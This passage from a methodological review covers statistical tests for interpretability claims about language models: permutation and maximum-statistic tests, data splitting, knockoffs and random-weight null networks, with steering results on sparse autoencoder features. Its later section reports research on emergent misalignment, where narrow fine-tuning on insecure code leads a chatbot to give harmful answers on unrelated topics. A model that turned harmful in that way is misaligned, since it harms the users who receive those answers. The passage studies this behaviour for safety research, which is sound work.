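The ranking score used z-scores, calculated by subtracting the average difference over all features from each feature's difference and dividing by the standard deviation across features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen left z-scores out of the permutation test because the z-scores were larger under random labels than under the real ones.

Suppose that with the real labels, the largest difference is 30 and the standard deviation of the differences across features is 1, so the top z-score is about 30. After shuffling, suppose the largest difference is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the top z-score is about 35. The shuffled labels give the higher z-score even though their largest difference is about 21 times smaller, because the z-score divides by the standard deviation, which is 25 times smaller.

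A permutation test is valid for any statistic chosen in advance, including z-scores, but with z-scores it would have very little power. Choosing between two statistics after seeing both results is also a small search, but it could hardly matter here, because doubling the p-value to correct for it gives .00995.

Raw differences have a disadvantage too, because features with large activations dominate the shuffled maxima. A feature with small activations may therefore fail the test however closely it follows the labels. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over all the answers would put the features on a common scale. This would also avoid the problem with the z-scores, because shuffling the labels doesn't change that standard deviation.

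### What steering showed

The selection test was almost certain to reject its null hypothesis, because answers about consciousness and answers about tomato soup obviously don't have interchangeable activations. The test also never measures the model's output, so it shows that the features carry information distinguishing the two kinds of answer, but not that the model uses this information. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore steered the model along the selected features.

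Subtracting F-phil at a strength of 1,000 lowered the share of introspective answers with philosophical words from 93 to 9 percent. Adding it at the same strength raised the share of practical answers with such words from zero to between 53 and 73 percent, depending on the prompt. Some of the drop could come from general damage, because subtracting F-phil also reduced the variety of words in the answers to 65 percent of normal, as did random directions of equal strength. General damage is much less likely to add words like "consciousness" to practical answers such as a soup recipe, so the increase is better evidence that F-phil affects the use of philosophical words.

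Another feature, F-disc, was most active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings, so the researchers labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They steered the model along it while asking questions such as "Are you sentient?".

| Steering coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

F-disc and a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B both affect the output, but not in the way their labels suggest. Adding F-disc at +500 often switched the model to a contemplative voice, whereas disclaimers should have stayed common if the feature simply produced them. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, so this change is partly a breakdown of the text. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where subtracting the similar feature lowered the disclaimer rate from 97 to 61 percent. The share of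 answers in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6 to 100 percent, while its vocabulary stayed almost as varied as normal.

### Searching over outcomes

The choice of what to measure can also bias a test in favour of the selected features. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted F-phil, F-disc and a third feature together, some answers were laid out like recipes but filled with meaningless codes. Their detector found such codes in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 answers for 50 random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount.

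Each random direction counts as one replicate. None of the 50 produced codes in more than 2 of its 48 answers, so the simulation p-value is 1/51, or about .02. This is much weaker evidence than the answer counts suggest. The code detector looks for strings such as "Vc. 100+", which occurred in the three features' own output, so it appears to have been designed around the result it was then used to test. A general detector of broken text flagged fewer answers for the three features (4.2 percent) than for the random directions (8.5 percent), the reverse of the code detector's result.

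In Gemma, the general detector showed that adding three features broke 58 percent of practical answers, compared with 1.7 percent for random directions. But subtracting the features at the same strength produced no such gap, and the researchers identified adding as the informative choice by looking at the results. With only five random directions in this comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6.

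They took more care when they screened 50 features for changes like F-disc's. They settled on the decision rule before generating 12,000 answers. The rule flagged only one feature, and the answers steered with it were repetitive nonsense. The rule also missed F-disc, because it required a feature's typical words to become rarer, and F-disc's became more common.

### Features that predict and features that act

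Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how well selecting features by their activations predicts the effect of intervening on them. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from .349 to .403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but their broader comparison also suggests that a feature's activation-based rank is a poor guide to its effect.

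Across four models, predictions from a linear probe had the right sign for the effect of removing a single feature in 17 to 35 percent of the cases where removal had any effect. Predictions from the model's gradient had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of those cases. The probe scored below 50 percent partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens.

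Guo and colleagues also found that sets of features chosen by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by probe weights. A score based on the output is therefore better suited to finding features that affect the output. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass per prompt, but it describes the effect of small changes. For most of the features tested, its predictions became inaccurate when steering reached five times the feature's highest observed activation.

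### Shuffling whole groups

The reliability of a maximum-statistic test depends on how well its shuffles are designed. Kong and Li (2026) give a careful example of the procedure in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, although they only decode information from activations and don't intervene on the network.

Kong and Li studied whether a language model's activations can be used to tell which question a piece of evidence bears on. In one example, households receive letters that remind them to install a smart meter and give energy-saving tips. Electricity use falls even in homes that cannot install a meter. This challenges the claim that the letters work only through the meters, but doesn't address the claim that they work by pressuring landlords to renovate. Kong and Li trained a linear classifier to sort prompts into four labels: the evidence favours the claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved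 or concerns a different target.

The training set had 144 prompts, eight from each of 18 scenarios. Prompts from the same scenario share most of their wording, so they are not independent. For each permutation, Kong and Li therefore drew one random relabelling per scenario and applied it to all eight prompts. For example, every "favours" in one scenario might become "challenges". Prompts in a scenario that shared a label still share one, and the relabelling removes only the labels' consistent meaning across scenarios.

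They then retrained the classifier and tested it on 49 separate pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair had the same evidence but different questions. With the real labels, the classifiers for three models got both prompts right in 18 to 21 pairs. None of the 1,000 permutations of the labels did as well, so p = 1/1,001 for each model, or .003 after Holm's correction.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled single answers instead, although they acknowledge that answers to the same prompt are not independent. To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a feature averages 31.55 on every introspective prompt and 0 on every practical one. Shuffling single answers then gives a difference between the two groups' averages with a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with about 5 when shuffling the 40 prompts as whole blocks.

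The observed 31.55 would be more than six standard deviations from zero, so the test would very probably still reject the overall null hypothesis. F-phil's 11.87 is less secure, because this one hypothetical feature would exceed it in about 1 percent of the block shuffles, and the maximum is taken over 32,000 features.

### Repeating the tuning

A researcher must also choose the classifier's settings. Kong and Li considered five values for the strength of a penalty that keeps their classifier's weights small. If a researcher reports the best of five settings for the real labels but uses one fixed setting for the shuffled labels, the comparison favours the real labels, which get five attempts instead of one. If the five results were independent, a nominal 5 percent test would reject a true null hypothesis 23 percent of the time.

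Kong and Li fixed the penalty before their main test. They also ran a version that chose it by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data to compare settings. Each of nine types of question had its own classifier, trained only on the other eight types. They chose the penalty again in every permutation, so the shuffled labels received the same tuning as the real ones. The tuned classifiers recovered 20 pairs, again with p = 1/1,001.

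Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the number of recovered pairs in Qwen3-8B from 21 to 29, but repeating this tuning for every permutation takes a lot of computation. Nine classifiers, each tuned over five penalties and six folds and then refitted, require 279 fits per permutation, or 279,000 for 1,000 permutations. That is manageable for a linear classifier on saved activations, but not for anything that requires running a large model each time.

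The same rule applies to steering. Shuffling the labels changes which autoencoder feature the search selects, but not any feature's effect on the output. For each shuffle, the researcher should rank all the features again, choose the layer and strength again, and steer with the top-ranked feature. The researcher can then compare the effect of the feature chosen using the real labels with the effects of those chosen using shuffled labels. If the choice of feature, layer and strength uses only saved activations, 200 shuffles require 200 extra steering experiments. If it involves trying several strengths, those trials must be repeated for every shuffle.

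### Splitting the data

The alternative is to choose the feature on one part of the data and test it on another. Because the second part had no influence on the choice, the test needs no correction for the thousands of features considered. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) split its data into three parts. The researchers used 60 percent of the data to train four autoencoders, one for each of two layers in two small language models. On the next 20 percent, they matched each feature with the next word or word fragment that it most strongly signalled. They took the 150 strongest features from each autoencoder, then removed them one at a time on the final 20 percent. A feature passed if removing it harmed predictions of its matched word or fragment more than other predictions,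 by over 1.96 standard errors.

Of the 405 features with a suitable control, 45 percent passed, compared with 0.5 percent of control features with similar activity. About 2.5 percent, or 10 of the 405, should pass by chance, so most of the roughly 180 that passed probably have real effects. But more than half the features failed, even though all had easily passed the selection test. Some of those may have real effects that the test lacked the power to detect.

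The selection test had also rejected all 16 null features that the researchers built to check it. This check was too easy to pass, because the null features were not selected from a larger set, while the real features were the best 150 of several thousand. For a fair check, the researchers would have needed to build several thousand null features and test the best of them.

### What each method costs

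Splitting the data takes little compute, but it reduces power because it leaves less data both for choosing a feature and for testing it. Suppose one of 16,000 independent features is real, and its score on the full data would average 6 standard errors above zero. On half the data, its score would average only 4.2 standard errors, not far above the 3.9 that the best irrelevant feature typically reaches. The table gives the approximate chance of finding the real feature at α = .05.

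| Procedure | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Maximum-statistic test on all the data | 93% |
| Choose one feature on half the data, test it on the other half | 60% |
| Choose ten features on half the data, test them on the other half with Bonferroni's correction | 80% |

Carrying several features forward recovers much of the lost power, because the real one no longer has to come first.

Splitting the data has two advantages that can justify the loss. It works with any method of choosing, including having a person read examples and pick whatever looks interesting, which nobody could repeat on 1,000 shuffled data sets. It also gives an estimate of the effect size that isn't inflated by the selection. The maximum-statistic test corrects the p-value but not the chosen feature's score, which is usually too high because the search tends to pick features that scored well partly by chance.

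The data used to select a feature must be fully separate from the data used to test it. If answers to the same prompt appear in both, a feature that responds to that prompt's wording can be selected and then pass the test for the same reason. The test data can also be used only once. If a feature fails and the researcher tries another on the same data, that data has become selection data.

### Accepting a few false positives

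Both methods try to avoid even one false positive. A researcher who wants a long list of candidates may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the accepted features. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that keep their correlations but have no link to the labels. A feature is accepted only if it predicts the label better than its knockoff, by a margin that depends on how often knockoffs outperform the originals.

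Enkhbayar applied the method to the sentiment of film reviews and accepted 129 features at a target rate of 10 percent. The method needs more examples than features, so he first cut 32,768 features to the 512 most active. He chose these without using the labels, so the cut doesn't bias the test, but it could discard rare features that matter.

He suggests that researchers could report that at most 10 percent of the 129 are false positives. But the guarantee limits only the average share over many repetitions, so the share in any one list can be higher. It also relies on a normal approximation to the features' distribution, which is doubtful for autoencoder features that are zero on most inputs. Knockoffs test only whether a feature predicts sentiment, not whether the model uses it.

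## Networks with random weights as the null

Most of the nulls so far keep the trained network and change the direction or the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes changing the network instead. The researcher runs the whole interpretability method on networks whose computation is random, then checks whether the trained network scores higher. This is a useful baseline for how well a probe reads information. It is harder to use for measuring a direction's effect on the output, because an untrained network differs from a trained one in ways unrelated to the concept.

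### From a dead fish to a random network

The paper is named after the 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon, and uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a method returns an explanation for a system that has no relevant mechanism. Correcting for multiple tests eliminates some of these cases, as it did the original. The harder cases are effects much larger than guessing would produce but no larger than those in a network with random weights. The proposed test has four steps.

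1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
3. Randomize the network, apply the whole method again, including any fitting, and record the new score. Repeat this B times.
4. Calculate the simulation p-value from the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

A test against twenty random networks can give a p-value as low as 1/21, or .048, and none of the networks needs training. There are several ways to build them, and each preserves different properties of the trained network.

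| Null | What it leaves intact | What a higher score for the real network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture, the inputs and the labels | Training improved the score somehow |
| Random weights in some blocks of layers | Everything learned in the other blocks | The learned weights in those blocks matter |
| Randomly rotated activations | All lengths and angles among the activations | The particular axes matter |
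| A partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training improved the score |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The labels are related to the activations |

Some of these nulls don't suit certain methods. Randomly rotating the activations is useless for testing a linear probe, because a probe refitted after the rotation is just as accurate. Randomly rotating only the fitted direction, and not the activations, produces an isotropic random direction.

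A network with entirely random weights is the broadest null, and rejecting it proves the least because training changes almost everything about a network. A higher score in the trained network shows that training mattered, but not which direction or concept was responsible.

### What probes find in untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments, each with 100 random networks. In one, linear probes used BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence, to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks.

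Random networks can do well here because even random weights give each word its own vector. A sentence containing "awful" then has a different average vector from one containing "superb", and the probe can learn which differences go with which label. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks tended to grow in later layers and the test may have lacked the power to confirm it.

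Only BERT's middle layers do better than the random networks on parts of speech. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and remains after a network with random weights processes them.

The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents where places are. Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations on place names. The random networks kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above. Probes on the word vectors alone had an R², the share of variance in the coordinates that they explained, of about .45. R² fell to about .38 by the last layer of the random networks, but rose slightly across the layers of the trained network. In the final layers, the trained network's R² was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random networks.

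This design separates what the layers contribute from what the word vectors already contain. Someone comparing the result with guessing instead would have attributed the whole .45 to the model's "map of the world".

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers raises it to 12/101, or .12, so no single layer could pass at .05. Passing would require at least 239 random networks. The maximum-statistic test needs fewer. It puts the layers on a common scale, then compares the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network.

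### Sparse autoencoders and causal analyses

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders recover apparently interpretable features from transformers with random weights. A feature may simply follow a pattern in the text, so the fact that a person or a language model can easily name it is weak evidence that the network learned it.

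Interventions don't automatically solve the problem. Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher fits an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable's value with its value from another input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

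Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a map aligning a neural network with an algorithm always exists if the map can be complex enough. They also showed that they could learn such maps in practice, even for networks that do not solve the task. They compared simple maps, such as rotations of the activations, with non-linear maps of varying size. A single direction allows far less freedom than a large non-linear map, so the result is less worrying for tests of a single direction. It matters more if the researcher searches over many directions or fits a flexible transformation before intervening.

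### More than one correct explanation

An explanation that beats random networks may not be the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting dead-salmon results "a low bar" and uses a tiny network to illustrate the remaining problem. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

Setting either A or B to zero leaves the output correct, because the other still carries the answer. These results therefore fit equally well with the network using A, B or both. Comparing the network with random networks would not help to choose between these explanations, however many random networks were used.

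A different intervention separates the explanations. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output changes to 1, whereas it would stay at 0 if the explanation with only B were correct. The same test on B rules out the explanation with only A. Similarly, for directions, removing either copy has no effect, but steering along either copy changes the output. In a large network, researchers may not know in advance which interventions would separate the explanations.

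### Concept directions in untrained networks

Untrained networks could also replace RCAV's negative controls, the concepts that seemed irrelevant to sharks and aprons. An untrained network cannot have learned to use any concept, so every rejection of the null would be a clear false positive. Pfau and colleagues considered this but pointed out that CAVs are often less accurate in untrained networks. A low false positive rate in untrained networks may therefore not carry over to trained ones.

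Suppose a classifier can barely tell stripes from dots in an untrained network. Its direction is mostly noise, much like the directions from shuffled labels, so a permutation test will reject about 5 percent of the time. In a trained network, the classifier may be nearly perfect, and its direction may also follow contrast, which does affect the output. The test could then reject far more often, for the same reason that RCAV's controls were hard to interpret, and running it on the untrained network would not reveal this problem.

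Lower accuracy also weakens random networks as a null. If their CAVs are poorly fitted, a trained network's CAV could score higher than theirs because the concept is easier to detect in the trained network, even if its later layers don't use the concept.

One way to avoid this is to randomize only the layers above the one where the CAV was fitted. The activations, the CAV and its accuracy then stay the same, and only the mapping from the activations to the output changes. Another is to train a network on shuffled labels, as the melanoma study did. Because that network has been trained, its activations may be more realistic than those of an untrained one.

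### Gradients in untrained networks

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, rejects random weights as the null for a different reason. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which training a chatbot on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. In one experiment, Nadaf tests whether the first training step pushes the language model Qwen2.5-14B towards such answers.

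The direction here is a vector in the space of the network's weights, not its activations, but the measurement is the same kind of slope as the sensitivity score:

R = ∇M · u

For a given test question, M is the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned answer. The vector u has one entry for each trained weight, which is 1 if the first training step would raise that weight and −1 if it would lower it. A positive R means the step favours the misaligned answer.

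Nadaf argues that gradients are orders of magnitude larger in a randomly initialized network, so R would describe "the numerics of a broken network". The paper gives no figure, but hypothetical numbers illustrate the concern. If u has length 1, the slope is the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and u. A trained network with a gradient of length 20 and a cosine of .02 has a slope of 0.4. A random network with a gradient of length 5,000 and a cosine of .001 has a slope of 5. The trained network would fail the test even though its cosine is 20 times as large.

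Using the cosine instead of the slope would remove the difference in scale. Probe accuracy does not have this problem because it runs from 0 to 1 in every network. The objection therefore applies only to statistics that depend on scale, not to random networks in general.

### Taking the null from a formula

Nadaf instead works out what R would look like if u had nothing to do with misalignment. Let g be the gradient and P the number of trained weights. Since u has P entries of 1 or −1, its length is √P, and

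cos = (g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + g_Pu_P) / (‖g‖·√P)

If the signs in u are random, each term in the dot product of u and g averages zero, and so does the product of any two different terms. The squares of the terms add up to ‖g‖². The cosine therefore has mean 0, variance 1/P and standard deviation 1/√P. This is the weight-space version of the 1/√d standard deviation for isotropic directions. With about 10 billion weights, the standard deviation is about 0.00001.

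Nadaf checked this by measuring one random vector of signs on 195 test items. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.0000086. Inverting the formula gives an effective dimension of about 10¹⁰, which matches the number of trained weights.

The formula is sound because it was derived for the quantity Nadaf computed, its one assumption is explicit, and it agrees with the measured spread. A similar check of the t-test in TCAV, running it on random images, would have revealed its false positives.

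A null can be too easy to reject even when its formula is correct. The table gives the average cosines for first training steps on different data.

| Training data | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| None (random signs) | .000003 |
| Insecure code | .0194 |
| The same code, presented as teaching material | .0179 |
| Secure code | .0184 |
| Helpful chat | .0235 |
| Insecure code, with answers matched to the wrong prompts | .0317 |

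Every direction from real text scores more than 2,000 standard deviations above zero by the formula, and helpful chat scores higher than insecure code. Rejecting the random-direction null therefore provides no evidence about misalignment.

### Flipping the signs of paired differences

To isolate the effect of bad intent, Nadaf subtracted the R for the teaching version from the R for the insecure version on each test item. The code is the same in both, so this removes most of what the two directions share. It also removes differences between items, such as question difficulty. Nadaf averaged the differences within 75 groups of items, each built around one prompt, then flipped the signs of the 75 averages at random 10,000 times.

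The difference in cosine averaged .0014, about 7 percent of the shared level, and was positive in 69 percent of groups. No set of random flips produced a difference this large, so the p-value was 1/10,001. Pairing made this small difference detectable. It was 0.50 standard deviations when measured within items, but only 0.08 when the two conditions were treated as separate samples.

Nadaf describes the sign-flip test as exact, because each difference is symmetric around zero under the null. The test also needs the differences to be independent, which depends on the null hypothesis. If the two directions are fixed and the prompts are an independent sample of possible prompts, the test is valid for the zero null, which is that these two directions have the same average effect. If the null is that the difference between the directions is random, the results for different prompts are not independent,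 because they all use the same two directions.

The problem appears in Nadaf's random direction, whose average cosine was .0000029, with a 95 percent interval, calculated across test items, of .0000016 to .0000041. A t-test on the 195 items would give t = 4.7, even though the direction was random by construction. This happens because the gradients for different items resemble each other, so a direction that happens to favour one misaligned answer tends to favour others. If the gradients for different prompts had an average pairwise cosine of only .1, a sign-flip test on 75 prompts would reject the null for about half of all random directions.

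Nadaf also simulated the paired test before running it on the model, and in the simulation the test rejected true nulls no more often than it should. A simulation can detect this problem only if its synthetic items share a direction and have similar gradients.

The observed difference is still more than 100 times the spread that the formula gives for random directions, so chance alignment in weight space is not a plausible explanation. The difference could come from the particular examples rather than from bad intent, because each direction came from a single batch of 64 examples. A stricter test would randomly swap the insecure and teaching versions of individual examples, recompute both directions and measure the difference again. This would make the batch of code the unit of replication instead of the test prompt.

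The difference in slopes also did not predict the models' final behaviour. After 375 training steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the teaching version.

### A formula for a different statistic

Another of Nadaf's comparisons shows why the formula has to match the statistic. Three models had been fine-tuned, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Nadaf measured how each one's activations had shifted from the original model's, then subtracted a component common to all three shifts. The average cosine between the remaining shifts was .90.

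The formula gives a typical cosine of 1/√5120, or .014, for two random directions in this model's 5,120 dimensions. Nadaf also simulated a null by adding random changes to the trained model's weights and processing the resulting shifts in the same way. Their average cosine was .11, about eight times the formula's value.

Nadaf attributes the gap to the subtraction, which leaves the remaining shifts correlated even if the models have nothing in common. The subtraction may not explain the whole gap, because the random changes already gave a cosine of .16 before it. The trained network probably turns different random changes to its weights into partly similar shifts in its activations. The formula for two independent random directions does not account for either effect.

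The observed .90 is far above both baselines, so the choice between them did not matter here. It would have mattered for a cosine of .10, which is seven times the formula's value but no higher than random changes to the weights typically produce.
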